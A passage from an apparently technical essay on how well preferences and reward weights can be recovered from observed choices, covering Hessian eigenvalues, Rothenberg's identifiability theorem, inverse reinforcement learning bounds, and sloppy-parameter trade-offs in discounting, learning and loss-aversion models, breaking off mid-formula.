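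A single pair of options gives a matrix with only one non-zero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector points along d. For the commuter choosing between train and bus, d = (20, −3), for 20 minutes saved and 3 dollars spent. With p = 0.62 and β = 1, the non-zero eigenvalue is 0.235 × (20² + 3²), or about 96. The eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is proportional to (3, 20). The true weights are 0.1 on a minute and 0.5 on a dollar. Adding 0.075 and 0.5 to them moves them in this direction, to 0.175 and 1, and leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. If the railway halves its fare, d becomes (20, −0.5). Adding the information from one morning at each fare gives a matrix whose smaller eigenvalue is about 0.5 instead of zero.

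### Four weights and a thousand choices

Suppose a letting agency records a tenant's choices between pairs of flats. The tenant follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and may care about four features.

1. Floor area.
2. Number of rooms.
3. Ceiling height.
4. The local climate.

The agency measures area and rooms in units that give the differences between paired flats a variance of 1. Larger flats have more rooms, so these differences have a correlation of 0.98. Ceiling heights, in metres, hardly vary. Their differences have a variance of 0.0004, or a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and no correlation with the other features. All the flats are in one city, so the climate never differs. If the tenant is close to indifferent between the flats in each pair and the differences average zero, the information per choice is 0.25 times their covariance matrix:

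$$I = 0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.98 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.98 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.0004 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian's four eigenvectors are the sum of the first two weights, their difference (both divided by √2 to give them length 1), the third weight, and the fourth weight.

| Combination | Eigenvalue | Standard error after 1,000 choices | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.045 |
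|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁ + w₂)/√2 | 0.495 | 0.045 | 1,000 |
| (w₁ − w₂)/√2 | 0.005 | 0.45 | about 100,000 |
| w₃ | 0.0001 | 3.2 | about 5 million |
| w₄ | 0 | infinite | no number is enough |

The weight on floor area depends equally on the first two combinations. Its standard error is √(½(1/495 + 1/5)), or 0.32, and nearly all of that is due to the 1/5 term, which comes from the difference.

Suppose the true weights on area and rooms are both 0.2 and the estimates equal them. The 95% confidence interval for the weight on area runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the agency cannot tell whether the tenant likes space. The interval for the sum of the two weights runs only from 0.28 to 0.52, so the agency can be confident that the tenant likes flats that are both larger and have more rooms.

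How much this matters depends on the prediction. If one flat exceeds another by one unit in both area and rooms, the agency can predict that the tenant will choose it between 57% and 63% of the time. If the first flat instead has one unit more area but one unit fewer rooms, the prediction depends on the difference between the weights, and the interval runs from 22% to 78%. The record contains practically no pairs of this second kind. For such a pair, the difference in area minus the difference in rooms is 2, while across the recorded pairs this quantity has a standard deviation of only 0.2.

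Knowing the other weights would help with only one of the three kinds of failure. If the agency learned the weight on rooms from another source, the standard error for area would fall from 0.32 to 0.063. Knowing both of those weights would not improve the estimate for ceiling height, whose effects are weak but separate from theirs. Neither knowing the other weights nor observing more choices within the same city would help estimate the weight on climate.

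### The procedure step by step

*Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations* (Monsalve-Bravo, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) analyses models of enzymes, ecosystems and heart cells in three core steps: fitting the model, calculating a matrix of sensitivities and decomposing that matrix. For reward parameters, it helps to separate the decisions that an observer has to make during the analysis.

1. Fit the model to find θ̂.
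2. Compute the Hessian at θ̂. For softmax choices with linear utilities, add up β² times the feature covariance over all the recorded choices.
3. Scale the parameters so that steps of equal length in different parameters are comparable.
4. Decompose the scaled matrix into eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Choose a threshold, and keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed it. These span the recoverable subspace.
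6. Project the estimate onto that subspace.
7. Report the combinations that remain, with their standard errors, in place of the single parameters.

The parameters need some scaling because the non-zero eigenvalues, and the combinations they belong to, depend on the parameters' units. Monsalve-Bravo and colleagues usually work with the logarithms of the parameters, so that a step is a percentage change and the combinations are products and quotients. Logarithms suit reaction rates and population sizes, which are always positive, but not reward weights, which can have either sign. Without logarithms the combinations are sums and differences, and Monsalve-Bravo and colleagues warn that large differences in the parameters' magnitudes can then hide the combinations that matter. An observer of choices can instead divide each feature by the standard deviation of its differences, or scale the weights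 by how much they vary under the prior.

Scaling can also make an eigenvector look more informative than it is. *Simultaneous Color Glass Condensate fit to deep inelastic scattering* (2026), which fits a model of particle collisions, separates each parameter's scale from the correlations before calculating joint uncertainties. When two correlated parameters have equal scales, the eigenvectors always lie at 45 degrees to the parameter axes, however strong the correlation is. The sum and difference of the weights on area and rooms would therefore have been the eigenvectors with a correlation of 0.1 as well as with 0.98. The strength of the correlation ρ affects only the eigenvalues, which are proportional to 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.98 gives a ratio of 99 to 1.

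If the observer has n choices and needs a standard error no larger than s for a combination of parameters, that combination's eigenvalue must be at least 1/(ns²). With 1,000 choices and s = 0.5, the threshold is 0.004, and two combinations in the tenant's record meet it. With s = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.1, and only one does.

A Bayesian observer can set the threshold by asking how much the data reduce the initial uncertainty. *Projected Stein Variational Newton* (2019), which describes a method for Bayesian inference with many parameters, ranks directions by the curvature of the log-likelihood relative to the precision of the prior (the inverse of its covariance). If the letting agency starts with a standard deviation of 1 for every weight, these ratios after 1,000 choices are 495, 5, 0.1 and 0, and the standard deviations along the four directions are 0.045, 0.41, 0.95 and 1. A ratio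 of 1 is a natural cut-off, since above it the data contribute more precision than the prior.

Comparing the Hessian with the prior also helps avoid mistaking an assumption in the prior for a finding from the data. Monsalve-Bravo and colleagues simulated five measurements of an enzyme reaction at a substrate concentration high enough for the reaction to reach its maximum speed. That speed depends only on the product of two parameters, the enzyme's concentration and its turnover rate. A third parameter, which governs the response at lower concentrations, has no effect. They gave this third parameter a narrow prior centred far from its true value. In their analysis of the posterior's spread, it appeared to be the best-determined quantity, although the data contained no information about it. When they scaled the Hessian by the prior, the analysis identified the product instead.

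The observer projects θ̂ by multiplying it by the sum of vvᵀ over the eigenvectors kept. If the observer keeps two combinations, the tenant's weights on area and rooms stay as estimated and the other two become zero. If the observer keeps one, the weights on area and rooms both become their average. These values are a normalisation, like the economist's anchor action, so a zero for ceiling height does not mean that the tenant is indifferent to it.

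In larger problems an eigenvector usually has some contribution from every parameter, so Monsalve-Bravo and colleagues drop coefficients smaller than about 0.2 to make the combinations readable. In their nine-parameter model of the electrical signal in a heart cell, this leaves one dominant combination of three parameters, which compares the strength of two currents that flow out of the cell with that of one current that flows in. In simulations, the predicted signal barely moved when they varied the three parameters but held the combination roughly constant, and it changed a great deal when they let the combination change. Neither the model's equations nor plots of pairs of parameters had made this relationship obvious.

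### Rothenberg's theorem

The quadratic approximation describes only a small region around the estimate. An eigenvalue of zero means that the likelihood has no curvature in some direction at that point, which is not the same as being exactly flat. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, established when the two coincide. Rothenberg applied the theorem mainly to systems of simultaneous linear equations, such as supply and demand, but it covers any model with a finite number of parameters that meets some smoothness conditions.

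Two parameter values are observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution of data. A value is locally identifiable if some region around it contains no other equivalent value. By Rothenberg's theorem, a value θ₀ is locally identifiable if and only if the Fisher information matrix at θ₀ is non-singular, meaning that it has no zero eigenvalue. According to the notes *Rothenberg (1971)*, the theorem requires θ₀ to be a regular point of the matrix, meaning that the matrix has the same rank (number of non-zero eigenvalues) at θ₀ and everywhere nearby.

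The proof uses the constant-rank condition to construct a curve of equivalent values. If the matrix is singular and its rank is constant, every point near θ₀ has a direction in which a small step leaves the distribution of data unchanged, and following these directions from point to point traces the curve. Conversely, if there are equivalent values arbitrarily close to θ₀, the lines joining them to θ₀ approach some direction in which the information must be zero.

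A matrix that is singular only at an isolated point gives no such curve. Suppose a utility difference equals θ³. Different values of θ give different choice probabilities, so θ is identifiable everywhere. But the slope of θ³ is zero at θ = 0, so the Fisher information is also zero there. The theorem does not apply at that point because the rank is 0 there and 1 everywhere else.

If a choice depends on the product of an unknown choice sensitivity β and an unknown reward w, the information matrix has one zero eigenvalue wherever that product is not zero. Its eigenvector corresponds to raising β by 1% and lowering w by 1%. Repeating such steps traces the curve on which β × w is constant, and the null direction changes along it. The eigenvector at any one point is only the tangent to that curve, which is one of several reasons the Hessian can mislead away from the estimate.

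Even when a parameter value is locally identifiable, a distant value may predict the same behaviour. Rothenberg gave a condition that rules this out for exponential families, in which the log-probability is linear in the parameters apart from terms that depend only on the data or only on the parameters. If the information matrix is non-singular throughout a convex set containing all the allowed values, every value is globally identifiable. Softmax choice with a known β and linear utilities has this form once the options are given, so an observer of the tenant's choices among flats who finds no zero eigenvalue can be sure that no distant set of weights fits equally well in the limit of unlimited data.

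### Sequential choices

When choices affect later choices, an action gives information about everything it leads to. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the Hessian for softmax agents with linear rewards and a fixed number of steps. They start from the entropy-regularised value J*(θ), which is the highest expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses that an agent with weights θ can achieve.

For a single choice, J* is the logarithm in the softmax likelihood divided by β. Its second derivative is therefore β times the feature covariance, which is the Fisher information divided by β. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same relation holds for whole trajectories, and that

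$$\nabla^2 J^*(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\, I(\theta) = \beta \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[A_t A_t^\top\big]$$

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information in one trajectory, and the sum runs over its steps. A_t has one entry for each feature, called the feature advantage, which is the amount of that feature the agent can expect to collect from then on after taking a given action, minus the amount it can expect on average from the same state. Feature advantages replace the differences φ_b − φ̄ in the single-choice formula.

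The agent that chooses between a climb leading to two berries and a level path leading to one shows how this works. With a discount of 0.9 for the second step, the climb is worth one unit of climbing and 1.8 discounted berries, and the level path is worth none and 0.9. The agent climbs 73% of the time and β = 1. Climbing then has feature advantages of 0.27 for climbing and 0.24 for berries, and the level path has −0.73 and −0.66. Averaging over the two actions gives

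$$\nabla^2 J^* = 0.197 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian has eigenvalues 0.356 and 0. Along the null direction, the weight on the climb rises by 0.9 for every 1 that the weight on a berry falls. After 1,000 episodes, the standard error of (weight on the climb) + 0.9 × (weight on a berry) is 0.07, while each weight alone has an infinite standard error.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in Corollary B.3 of their paper that the unidentifiable directions are exactly those in the kernel of this Hessian, meaning the directions it sends to zero.

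1. For any change ξ in the weights, ξᵀ∇²J*ξ is β times a sum of expected squares. Each square is the advantage that an action would have if ξ·φ were the whole reward. The sum can be zero only if all these advantages are zero wherever the agent can go.
2. If no action has an advantage over another, then ξ·φ is a potential-shaping term, apart from any changes in places that the agent never reaches.
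3. Such changes leave the distribution of trajectories the same, and no other changes do.

The traveller's progress towards a destination is a potential-shaping term, so its row and column in the Hessian consist entirely of zeros.

The null directions are the same whatever the agent values, so those found at one value of θ hold for every value, which Rothenberg's theorem does not guarantee in general. This is true even if some places are unreachable, because a softmax agent takes every action with positive probability and so can reach the same places whatever its rewards. An observer who knows the features and the dynamics can therefore find the null directions before seeing any choices, for example by computing the Hessian for an agent with weights of zero, which acts at random. The non-zero eigenvalues depend on θ, so estimating how precisely the other combinations can be recovered requires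 at least a rough idea of the agent's weights.

The same approach extends to parameters other than reward weights. In *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, Cao, Wu and Xu (2024) consider an automated investment adviser that learns a client's utility function and discount factor from past behaviour. Here the derivatives of the action values Q with respect to each parameter replace the feature advantages. For the discount factor, that derivative is the discounted sum of the values of the states the client can expect to visit. An action therefore helps to identify the discount factor if it changes the value of the client's future prospects, rather than the immediate payoff. Cao, Wu and Xu prove that the log-likelihood has zero slope at the client's true parameters and is concave around them, so a gradient-based search that starts close enough can move towards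 them.

### Fitting when transitions are random

The first step of the procedure, finding the best fit, is harder when the outcomes of actions are partly random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mainly study an alternative to maximum likelihood called min-max inverse reinforcement learning, which minimises the average of

$$J^*(\theta) - \theta\cdot\varphi(\tau)$$

over the observed trajectories, where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along trajectory τ. At the minimum, an agent with the estimated weights would collect the same features on average as the observed agent did. The second term is linear in θ, so the curvature of this loss is always the curvature of J*, whatever the data.

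If the starting state and the dynamics are deterministic, the min-max loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by β. Otherwise the two differ by a term that depends on which random transitions occurred, and this term averages out with unlimited data but not in a finite record. The min-max loss is always convex, so any local minimum is a global one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the negative log-likelihood can be non-convex even in a problem with two states, two actions and two steps. For a single observed trajectory, it is 1.29 at one pair of weights and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them. A search that only moves downhill might be unable to cross such a ridge.

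The min-max loss has no curvature along a null direction, but in a finite record it can have a slope, because the features that the agent happened to collect differ from their expected values. Minimising the loss would then push the estimate along that direction until it reached the observer's limit on the weights. To prevent this, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) projects the weights onto the identifiable subspace inside the loss, so that all weights with the same observable consequences receive the same loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the same projection for problems that have null directions.

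### How fast the errors shrink

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure recovery with a curvature-weighted error, the squared Hessian norm eᵀHe, where e = θ̂ − θ and H now stands for ∇²J*. This weights the squared error along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ. If β = 1 and the model is right, the squared error along an eigenvector is typically 1/(nλ), so every identifiable direction contributes the same amount, 1/n, whether λ is large or small.

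For the tenant, three identifiable directions and 1,000 choices give an expected squared error of about 0.003 in the Hessian norm. The ordinary squared error over the same three directions is about 10, almost all of it from ceiling height. The error in the Hessian norm can therefore be small even when a weight is almost entirely unknown. A small error in this norm does guarantee good imitation, because close to the true weights the squared error is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the divergence between the trajectories that the true and estimated weights produce.

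Their main theorem puts an upper limit on this error for the min-max estimator. With enough trajectories, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d_\star \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n². The effective dimension d⋆ compares the variability of the agent's feature totals with the curvature. If the model is right and the dynamics are deterministic, it is the number of weights divided by β. Random transitions make it larger, because luck then adds to the variation in the totals without adding information about the agent's preferences. Earlier guarantees for imitation by inverse reinforcement learning shrank only as 1/√n, so that a tenfold improvement took a hundred times as many trajectories instead of ten times as many.

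The number of trajectories needed grows as the smallest positive eigenvalue falls, because the Hessian changes as θ moves. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it changes by at most a factor that grows exponentially with the distance, and the quadratic analysis holds only once the estimate is close enough for this factor to be modest. In a weak direction, the estimate needs more trajectories to get that close. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version that holds for any number of trajectories, but with larger constants.

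The theorem does not require any reward in the class to reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly. If none does, the estimate approaches the weights that fit best, but the simple formula 1/√(nλ) for the standard errors no longer holds. The covariance of the estimate is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1} G\, H^{-1}$$

where G is the covariance of the slope of the loss from one trajectory to the next. For the min-max loss, G is the covariance of the feature totals. The same correction is necessary when the model is right but the transitions are random. An observer who uses only the eigenvalues of H in these cases may report standard errors that are too small.

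A lower bound limits how much a better estimator could reduce the error. Even if the observer already knows that the true weights lie in a small neighbourhood of some known point, for any estimator and all sufficiently large n, that neighbourhood contains weights for which the squared error in the Hessian norm is at least a constant times d/(βn) with probability at least one half, where d is the number of weights. When the model is right and the dynamics are deterministic, this matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. With random transitions, a gap can remain. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could close it, but it is unclear whether any method can do so with a reasonable amount of computation, because the likelihood may not be convex.

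In the deterministic case, a better analysis of the same record cannot improve much on these rates. Observing more choices improves the estimates at a rate set by the eigenvalues. Observing choices made under other dynamics can change the eigenvalues, so Villin and colleagues use the Hessian to decide where to observe the agent next.

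## Parameters that trade off and parameters that barely matter: the evidence

Among the three identifiable combinations in the tenant's choices between flats, the largest eigenvalue was about 5,000 times the smallest. The range is often much wider in models fitted to real data. Researchers call the strong directions "stiff" and the weak ones "sloppy", and they call a model sloppy when its eigenvalues span many powers of ten.

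### Wide spreads in biology and economics

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of processes in cells, such as metabolism and daily rhythms, with between about ten and more than two hundred parameters each. For each model, they measured how much the predicted concentrations changed as the parameters moved away from their published values, and computed the Hessian of that measure. In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The parameter combination that affected the predictions least could therefore typically vary a thousand times as far as the one that affected them most, with the same effect on the predictions. The eigenvalues were also roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so no clear gap separated the recoverable combinations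 from the rest.

Parameters can remain uncertain even when data are plentiful. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated the uncertainty left after fitting each model, assumed to be exactly right, to 100 measurements per parameter with a 10% error in each measurement. In most of the models, many parameters still had 95% intervals whose upper end was more than twice the lower end.

Hass, Loos and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmark problems for dynamic modeling of intracellular processes*, looked for the same pattern in 20 biological models with real laboratory measurements. In 19 of them, the eigenvalues of the Fisher information spread over more than six orders of magnitude. In most, the spread was more than 15 orders, partly because some parameters were completely non-identifiable. The exception was a 13-parameter model of a plant enzyme with 77 measurements, where the eigenvalues spread over only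 2.13 orders. They take this as a sign that the spread depends on experimental design.

In *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models* (2021), Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues studied six standard models, in which households and firms plan ahead while random shocks hit the economy, and one simulation of many interacting firms. All seven had widely spread eigenvalues. In the simulation, most were about 100,000 times smaller than the largest, so estimating the weakest combination as precisely as the strongest would take about 100,000 times as much data. In the standard models, the strongest combinations mostly involved the size and persistence of the shocks, and the deeper economic parameters usually had little influence.

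The biological models do not involve utilities. Households in the macroeconomic models maximise utility, but the models' outputs are series for a whole economy, not individual choices. These studies therefore show only that the pattern is common in models with many parameters. Researchers also disagree about whether a wide spread means that parameters are unidentifiable.

### Why similar parameters compensate for one another

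Waterfall, Casey and colleagues (2006), in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, explain the pattern with an example from radioactivity. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of several radioactive substances and a detector records only their total radiation. If one substance decays a little faster and another a little slower, the total hardly changes. With the logarithms of the decay rates q₁, q₂, … as parameters, and measurements evenly spaced in the logarithm of time, the Hessian is

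$$H_{ij} = \frac{2\,q_i q_j}{(q_i+q_j)^2}$$

For two substances, the diagonal entries are 0.5. If one decays ten times as fast as the other, the eigenvalues are 0.67 and 0.33, and the observer can estimate both rates about equally well. If it decays twice as fast, the eigenvalues are 0.94 and 0.06, and if it decays only 10% faster, they are 0.9989 and 0.0011, a ratio of about 880. The strong combination is the sum of the two parameters and the weak one is their difference, as with the tenant's weights on area and rooms. For a mixture of twelve common radioactive substances, Waterfall and colleagues found that each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and that the smallest was 10 billion times smaller than the largest.

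Similarly, choices don't reveal the separate components of utility, because they depend only on each option's total utility. The formula would apply to an agent whose discounting was an average of several exponential curves, if an observer could measure that average.

Waterfall and colleagues generalise the example in an argument that uses a Vandermonde matrix, whose rows are successive powers of a list of numbers.

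1. Suppose that swapping any two parameters leaves the predictions unchanged, and that all the parameters lie within a small distance ε of a common value. Let εⱼ be parameter j's distance from that value.
2. The predictions then depend on the parameters only through the sums of their powers: Σεⱼ, Σεⱼ², Σεⱼ³ and so on.
3. Moving parameter j changes the k-th sum at a rate of kεⱼᵏ⁻¹. Apart from the factor k, these rates form a Vandermonde matrix. Its first row consists entirely of ones, its second row contains the distances εⱼ, and its third row contains their squares.
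4. The row of ones means that, to a first approximation, every parameter has the same effect, so the data reveal little beyond their sum. Differences between parameters show up only through the later rows, each smaller than the last by a factor of about ε.
5. The Hessian contains this matrix twice, which squares the factors. The m-th largest eigenvalue is therefore at most of order ε²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾.

With ε = 0.1, each eigenvalue is about a hundred times smaller than the one before, so the eigenvalues of a four-parameter model span a factor of about a million. The last step relies on a conjecture about matrices that Waterfall and colleagues support with approximations and numerical tests but do not prove. Few real models treat all their parameters symmetrically, but Waterfall and colleagues suggest that they contain groups of nearly interchangeable parameters, and that the argument applies within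 each group.

Some models with many parameters have eigenvalues that stay fairly close together. Waterfall and colleagues give the example of linear regression on randomly scattered data. Softmax choice with linear utilities and a known β is similar, since its Hessian is a weighted covariance matrix of the features. If area and number of rooms varied independently and equally among the flats, the tenant's two weights would be equally easy to recover. Weak directions also arise when the model has exponents, discount rates or learning rates whose effects have similar shapes.

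How well the data determine the parameters also depends on which parameters are chosen. Suppose an economist writes the utility of money as a sum of powers, θ₁x + θ₂x² + θ₃x³. Between 0 and 1, all three powers rise from zero to one, so a little more of one can make up for a little less of another. Waterfall and colleagues show that when a polynomial is fitted to data evenly spaced over this range, the coefficients of the powers have widely spread eigenvalues, while those of the Legendre polynomials, which have very different shapes, all have the same eigenvalue. Both sets of coefficients describe the same curves, so switching to Legendre polynomials gives the economist coefficients that the data determine well but leaves θ₂ and θ₃ as uncertain as before.

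A model can make precise predictions even when its parameters are uncertain. Gutenkunst and colleagues describe an earlier model of cell signalling with 48 parameters, fitted to 68 measurements. Every parameter's 95% interval spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model made usefully precise predictions about new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of those predictions. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, explain that this works as long as the predictions depend on the same strong combinations of parameters as the data.

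Measuring each parameter separately has the opposite problem. Suppose the letting agency interviewed the tenant and estimated the weights on area and rooms with independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.32. The record of choices gives the same precision for each weight alone, but the standard error of their sum would be 0.45 from the interview, compared with 0.06 from the choices. Predictions based on the interview would therefore be much worse for choices between typical flats, but better for choices between large flats with few rooms and small flats with many.

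### Impatience and the shape of discounting

In *Formal Comparison of Dual-Parameter Temporal Discounting Models in Controls and Pathological Gamblers*, Peters, Miedl and Büchel (2012) fitted several discounting models to choices between money now and more money later. The immediate reward was always 20 euros, and the delays ranged from hours to about six months. Separate datasets came from 86 healthy people whose choices could be paid out for real, 112 healthy people who chose between hypothetical amounts, and 17 pathological gamblers. Three of the models had two discounting parameters in addition to the choice sensitivity in the softmax rule. They value a reward of amount A after delay D as follows.

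| Model | Value of the delayed reward |
|---|---|
| Green and Myerson | A / (1 + kD)ˢ |
| Rachlin | A / (1 + kDˢ) |
| Constant sensitivity | A × exp(−(aD)ᵇ) |

The constant-sensitivity model, in which a measures impatience and b measures sensitivity to time, fitted best overall. To see how the parameters were correlated within each person's fit, Peters and colleagues inverted each participant's Hessian to get a covariance matrix. For the constant-sensitivity model, they could not do this for 29 of the 86 participants in the first dataset, 28 of the 112 in the second, and 2 of the 17 gamblers. Peters and colleagues note that this can happen when an estimate lies near the edge of its allowed range, or on a flat part or ridge of the likelihood. The impatience parameter was often very close to zero.

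When they refitted the model with that parameter rescaled by a factor of 100, the failures fell to 11, 12 and 1. Rescaling a parameter cannot remove a true null direction, because it multiplies a row and a column of the Hessian by a constant, which leaves the rank unchanged. So for at least 35 of the 59 participants, the failure came from the computation rather than from their choices. One likely cause is that Peters and colleagues estimated the second derivatives by changing each parameter in steps of 0.001, while the median impatience in the first dataset was only about 0.005. The other 24 failures could be due to real ridges in the likelihood or to further numerical problems.

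In the Green–Myerson and Rachlin models, k and s had a strong negative correlation. In the Green–Myerson formula, this happens because (1 + kD)ˢ is approximately 1 + skD when kD is small, so only the product of k and s can be recovered from short delays. With k = 0.01 and s = 1, a reward of 100 euros is worth 93.5 euros after 7 days' delay and 76.9 after 30. With k = 0.02 and s = 0.5, it is worth 93.7 and 79.1. The two curves separate clearly only at longer delays, and at 180 days the values are 35.7 and 46.6 euros.

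The corresponding correlation in the constant-sensitivity model was much weaker. All three models fitted the data closely, so this difference is largely due to how each model divides the curve's shape among its parameters. It may also have affected the comparison between the gamblers and 18 matched controls. The gamblers had significantly higher impatience in the constant-sensitivity model, but neither of the other two models showed a significant difference in any parameter. Peters and colleagues suggest that trade-offs between parameters hid the group difference in those two models. With only 35 people in the comparison, chance could also have contributed.

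### Learning rate and choice sensitivity

Another trade-off appears when people learn the value of options by trying them. In the usual model, a person has an expected value Q for each option and updates it after receiving a reward r:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

The learning rate α sets how far each outcome moves the expectation Q. The person chooses by the softmax rule with sensitivity β. If expectations start at zero, a first reward of 1 raises Q to α and the exponent in the softmax rule to βα, so the next choice depends only on that product.

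A person with α = 0.1 and β = 5 makes nearly the same choices as one with α = 0.05 and β = 10 when one option is always rewarded and the alternative stays at zero. After one reward, both choose the rewarded option 62% of the time. After five rewards, they choose it 89% and 91% of the time. After 50 rewards, the option's value multiplied by β is 5.0 for the first person and 9.2 for the second, but both choose it more than 99% of the time. These choices don't separate α from β well, because the early ones are informative only about the product αβ and the late ones are too predictable. Options with less certain rewards, or rewards that change, separate the parameters better.

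If β stands for how strongly a person responds to outcomes, its trade-off with the learning rate, α, makes it harder to infer what they value, because someone who cares a lot about rewards but learns slowly can look like someone who cares less and learns quickly. *Metabolism and the Mind* (2025), a study of blood sugar control and learning, dropped its planned separate estimates of sensitivity to reward and punishment because the sensitivities traded off with the corresponding learning rates. Another option is to report the combination. *Reinforcement learning with associative or discriminative generalization across states and actions*, a brain-imaging study, calculated the logarithm of participants' total learning rate divided by the softmax temperature (the inverse of sensitivity), which is the logarithm of α × β. This correlated with the accuracy of people's choices at 0.55 in one dataset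 and 0.65 in another.

Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, ran a recovery test, in which researchers simulate choices from known parameters, fit the model to those choices, and correlate the estimates with the true values. They simulated 100 people doing a reversal task, in which each person chooses 250 times between two shapes and the better shape changes from time to time. The model had a sensitivity, one learning rate for gains and another for losses, and a parameter κ. When a person sees the outcome of the chosen option, κ controls how far their expectation for the other option moves in the opposite direction, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (as much as for the chosen option).

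| Fitting method | Sensitivity | Learning rate, gains | Learning rate, losses | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Maximum likelihood weighted by a prior | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.89 | about 0 |

Every method recovered the first three parameters well, but none recovered κ well. This may be partly because κ has a similar effect to the other parameters. After a first outcome of r, the two expectations differ by αr(1 + κ), so at that point raising κ has the same effect as raising the learning rate or the sensitivity. Recovery of κ also depended on the task. In a simpler task without reversals, its recovery score was 0.71 by maximum likelihood and 0.66 with the prior, but −0.08 by the hierarchical method.

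A recovery correlation depends on how much people differ as well as on how precise the estimates are. If each estimate is the true value plus independent noise, the squared correlation is S/(S + E), where S is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the noise. Suppose an observer estimates each tenant's weight on floor area with a standard error of 0.32. The correlation will be 0.95 if the tenants' true weights have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.71 if they have a standard deviation of 0.32. Schaaf and colleagues drew their simulated people from distributions fitted to real participants, so a low correlation for κ could partly reflect a narrow range of true values.

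### Whether priors help

Many researchers try to improve weak estimates by using data from other people. Spektor and Kellen (2018) tested one such method, proposed by Samuel Gershman, in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*. The method fits one group of people and uses the distribution of their estimates as the prior for another group. Their simulations drew on an experiment in which 166 people each made about 100 choices between two options with uncertain rewards. The prior did not systematically improve the recovery of learning rates and sensitivities, but small changes to the experiment clearly did. The method was also fragile when the prior did not match the true distribution.

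Spektor and Kellen explain that the prior in this method treats each parameter separately, so it can rule out unusual values of the learning rate and of the sensitivity but cannot determine which of many ordinary pairs is right. For a model of risky choice, they also tried a fully Bayesian version that included the correlations between parameters, but it did not reliably improve recovery either. The prior may also be wrong, since it comes from estimates affected by the same trade-offs.

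Schaaf and colleagues had better results with priors. In their simpler task, for a model without κ, a prior raised the recovery of sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.83 and of the learning rate for gains from 0.48 to 0.61. But they drew the simulated people from the same distributions they used as priors, so the priors were correct by construction. A good prior can reduce the noise in individual estimates, but an observer of real people cannot be sure of having one.

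Poorly recovered parameters can also support contradictory descriptions of the same person. Spektor and Kellen cite a study by Humphries and colleagues (2015) of the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from decks with different gains and losses. The best fit to one participant's choices described a person with a good memory who chose impulsively and consistently. Another set of parameters fitted equally well but described someone with a poor memory who chose inconsistently and paid more attention to losses than to gains.

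### Loss aversion and the curvature of losses

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979 as an account of choice under risk, lets people weigh losses more heavily than gains. In the form that Spektor and Kellen discuss, a loss of x has the value

$$v(-x) = -\lambda\, x^{\alpha}$$

Here λ is loss aversion, and α determines how quickly sensitivity fades as losses grow. Spektor and Kellen report that Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) found λ and α extremely hard to recover, because each can compensate for the other while worsening the fit little or not at all.

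The logarithm of the size of v is log λ + α log x, which is a straight line in log x with intercept log λ and slope α. If all the losses are of similar size, the data determine the height of the line there but not its slope, so different pairs of λ and α can fit about equally well. For example, a person with λ = 2.25 and α = 0.88 and a person with λ = 3.41 and α = 0.7 both give a loss of 10 a value of about −17.1.

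| Loss | Value with λ = 2.25, α = 0.88 | Value with λ = 3.41, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| 8 | −14.0 | −14.6 |
| 10 | −17.1 | −17.1 |
| 12 | −20.0 | −19.4 |
| 100 | −129 | −86 |

For losses between 8 and 12, the values differ by at most about 4%, although the second person's loss aversion is 50% higher. More choices in this range would distinguish the two people only slowly, and a few choices with much larger or smaller losses would do it faster.

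Nilsson and colleagues instead simplified the model by giving losses the same exponent as gains. The gains then determine α, which makes λ easier to recover. But if a person's sensitivity fades faster for losses than for gains, the difference in curvature will distort the estimate of loss aversion under this restriction.

### The cost of a new engine

The decisions about bus engines that John Rust modelled in 1987 involve a trade-off between the cost of replacing an engine and the discount factor. In a simplified version, a maintenance manager can pay R now for an engine that will save s this year and in each of the next four years. With costs in units of utility and a sensitivity of 1, the advantage of replacing the engine is

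$$D = s\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4) - R$$

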